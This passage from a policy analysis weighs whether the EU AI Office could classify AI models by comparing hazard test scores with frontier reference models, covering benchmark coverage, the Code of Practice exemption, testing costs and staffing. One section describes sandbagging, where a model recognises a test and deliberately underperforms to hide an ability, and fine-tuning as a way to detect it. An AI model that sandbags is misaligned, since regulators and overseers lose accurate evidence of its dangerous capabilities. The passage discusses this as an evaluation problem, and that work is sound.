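
Comparison is harder still in biology, where the companies use different thresholds. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with making known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. If Anthropic rates one model CB-1 and OpenAI rates another High, a regulator can't tell from those ratings which model would help an attacker more.

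Published figures can also change. Less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) noted in the card's change log that it had updated some alignment evaluations and added new results. Those evaluations concern Astra's behaviour, not its hacking ability, but a regulator relying on any figure from a card would need to record the test version.

### One evaluator and one test

Most of these problems disappear when a single evaluator tests all the models under the same conditions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports such a comparison on AISI's most demanding cyber range, which imitates a hardened corporate network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, failed all 12.

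It is clear without statistics that Sol falls short of the other two models. If GPT-6 Astra were the reference model, the Commission could confidently place GPT-6.2 Astra above the threshold and Sol below it. But the range can't show which of the two Astra models is better, and it won't help rank future models that also complete every test.

The EU can't rely on AISI for this work. It is a British body, and Anthropic didn't give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release, as Martino Lena notes. The AI Office has its own legal powers to demand documentation and evaluate models, so it could require access to both the candidate and the reference model, as long as both providers are subject to the Act.

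### What common benchmarks cover

The Commission might not need separate hazard tests if the results of ordinary benchmarks already showed hazardous capabilities. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how much of the Code's list of capabilities such benchmarks cover. They took 194,955 questions from six widely used or recent benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and used a language model to classify which capabilities each question tests. They first compared the model's classifications with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. For capabilities, agreement was 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

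| Capability in the Code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Handling several kinds of media | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Using tools | 191 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
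| Working autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

Only 48 of the benchmark questions, about one in 4,000, concern hacking or weapons. Even the largest figure is misleading, because most of the questions in that row just describe an image or diagram in words. Far more questions concern propensities, including over 100,000 that Prandi and colleagues count as tests of hallucination.

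They also grouped the questions by the Code's four specified risks. Coverage was 0.8% for cyber offence, 1.7% for weapons, 0.4% for loss of control and 88.2% for harmful manipulation. The manipulation figure consists mostly of questions about hallucination and bias, so it is a poor measure of how well manipulation itself is covered.

Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, which they considered less relevant to safety. Their sample also includes none of the six benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. One of those six, MLE-bench, tests skills needed for automating AI research, for which the table shows zero. The study lists 13 capabilities instead of the final Code's 14 because it omits those that could seriously infringe fundamental rights. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission more specialised tests, many of them confidential.

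The counts therefore show that a regulator can't read a model's hacking ability from its score on a common knowledge test. They don't show that good hazard tests are lacking, because the study didn't cover tests such as AISI's cyber ranges. They also don't refute the argument that broad scores predict hazards, because that argument doesn't require the benchmarks to include questions about hacking.

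### The Code's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models already compares models one risk at a time. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The provider must also know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question:

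- The provider doesn't foresee any "materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model.
- On lightweight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk, its scores are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.
- There are "no known differences in the model's capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations" that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is materially higher.

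The rule is good evidence that hazards can be compared without an eight-week laboratory trial. The experts who drafted it thought lightweight benchmarks reliable enough to decide, alongside the other conditions, whether a provider may skip independent external evaluation. The exemption could affect many models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, calls it broad and gives the example of a company that releases large, medium and small models together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it may not have to repeat all the work.

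Anthropic already reasons in much the same way. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had judged very low, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because those two models are better at cyber tasks than Sonnet 5 but much worse than Mythos 5.

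Both examples compare models from the same company, and the Code's rule works best for such comparisons. A provider automatically knows enough about its own models to use them as references. To use another company's model, it needs all the information that a full risk assessment would require, including the model's parameters, so it can rarely use a competitor's closed model. The AI Office can compare models across companies more easily because it receives reports from several providers and can evaluate their models itself.

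The rule also handles uncertainty in a way that suits only some classification decisions. Suppose the reference model solves 50 of 100 hacking tasks and the new model solves 45. If the results are independent, two equally good models would typically differ by about seven tasks, so a gap of five doesn't show that the new model is weaker. The Code requires the provider to leave a wide enough safety margin, and a model within that margin must go through the full assessment.

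In a rebuttal, uncertainty also counts against the provider, because the provider has to prove its case. The Code's rule would therefore work well for deciding whether a large model lags behind the frontier on each hazard. It is less useful for designation, where the Commission has to prove that a model matches the frontier. If a model scored 45 and the frontier scored 50, the scores would be too close for the provider to win a rebuttal, but the Commission might still be unable to justify a designation.

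The rule requires general benchmarks as well as hazard tests, and it takes account of propensities and safeguards, which Article 3(64) leaves out. Both features count against relying on hazard scores alone. Elsewhere, the Code exempts a model from the security requirements if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, but, like the Act, it does not specify which capabilities to compare.

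### Cost and the incentive to score low

Hobbhahn and colleagues allow three days per benchmark, so one person could run their six benchmarks in about 18 days. For hazard evaluations, the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. At that minimum, a team that assessed the four specified risks one after another would need 80 business days, or about four months. That period includes designing, adapting and debugging the tests, so a regulator that reused a finished test would need less.

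The money and time needed for testing also differ greatly between hazards. Enclave's hacking test of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash cost $4.65, while the biology trial by Hong and colleagues would have taken its participants nearly 24,000 hours in total if everyone had attended every session. The Commission could afford to run automated hacking tests on many models, but it could hardly order a laboratory trial each time a provider contested its classification.

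A provider that wants to avoid the systemic-risk classification has a reason to score low on whatever test determines it. A low mathematics score also makes the product look bad to customers, whereas a low score for help with weapons does almost no commercial harm and makes the model look safer. Hacking falls in between, because a company that sells to security teams wants to show that its model can find flaws. Anthropic, for instance, presents Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it has released.

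Some ways of lowering a hazard score are welcome, such as filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, which makes the model less able to help with an attack. Providers get no credit for this under a broad comparison, so a hazard comparison creates the better incentive, provided that testers can tell a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but does not show it in tests.

A provider can hide a model's ability by giving the model poor tools or stopping the test early. A model may also hide an ability without being told to, if it recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's Risk Report lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

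The Code requires providers to draw out at least as much of a model's capability in testing as the relevant attackers could. One method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. If a model solves 30% of hacking tasks, and brief fine-tuning on similar tasks raises that to 70%, it probably had much of the ability already. This kind of testing requires access to the model's inner workings or a cooperative provider, and a regulator would have to apply it equally to the reference model.

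### The AI Office's resources

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They also warned in July 2025 that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. A relative test depends on that work, because the regulator must know which model leads in each hazard to choose a reference model.

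If four people spent 20 working days on each of four hazards, assessing one contested model would take roughly 320 working days, or about a year and a half of one person's time. Without outside help, the unit's 36 people could handle several such cases a year alongside their other duties, but not the hundreds of models that, according to estimates the chairs cite, will exceed the compute threshold within a few years.

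The AI Office is also preparing to rely on outside evaluators. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for judging evaluators' qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, the AI Office wants to develop a system for scoring evaluators on these criteria. This would also help with classification, because a provider is less likely to succeed in challenging a result from an evaluator whose competence the AI Office has already assessed.

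In late November, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about what access evaluators should have, when a provider may redact or delay their findings, and how a report should indicate what is missing.

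Embedded evaluators could find out whether a company counted refusals as successes or stopped a test early. But to compare models from different companies, evaluators in each company would have to run the same tests under the same conditions and be free to share the scores with the AI Office. The workshop also concerns models already in the systemic-risk class, so it won't help much with a model below the compute threshold, whose provider has no duty to arrange such evaluations.

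### The weaknesses of general benchmarks

Supporters of a hazard comparison can reply that general benchmarks have many of the same faults. Several of the six that Hobbhahn and colleagues chose are already saturated or unreliable, and benchmark questions can end up in training data. Prandi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4's training included data from two mathematics benchmarks. Companies also don't always use the public version of a general measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes the company's internal version of ECI, a general capability index, from the public leaderboard.

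A regulator that rejects hazard tests just because they saturate, leak or exist in several versions must therefore reject general benchmarks too, since they have the same faults. Article 51 requires only that the tools be "appropriate". But hazard tests differ from general benchmarks in two ways. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark and find its faults, whereas only a few people can check a secret hacking test. And a single faulty hazard test can decide the outcome if matching the frontier on any one hazard is enough for a model to count as posing systemic risk.

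The Commission could reduce the second problem by designating a model only when two independently built tests of the same hazard both indicate that it is dangerous. It would miss some dangerous models that only one test identifies, but its decisions would be easier to defend in court. This would add little cost for hacking, where several automated tests already exist. For biology, a second test of knowledge would be affordable, but a second laboratory trial would not.
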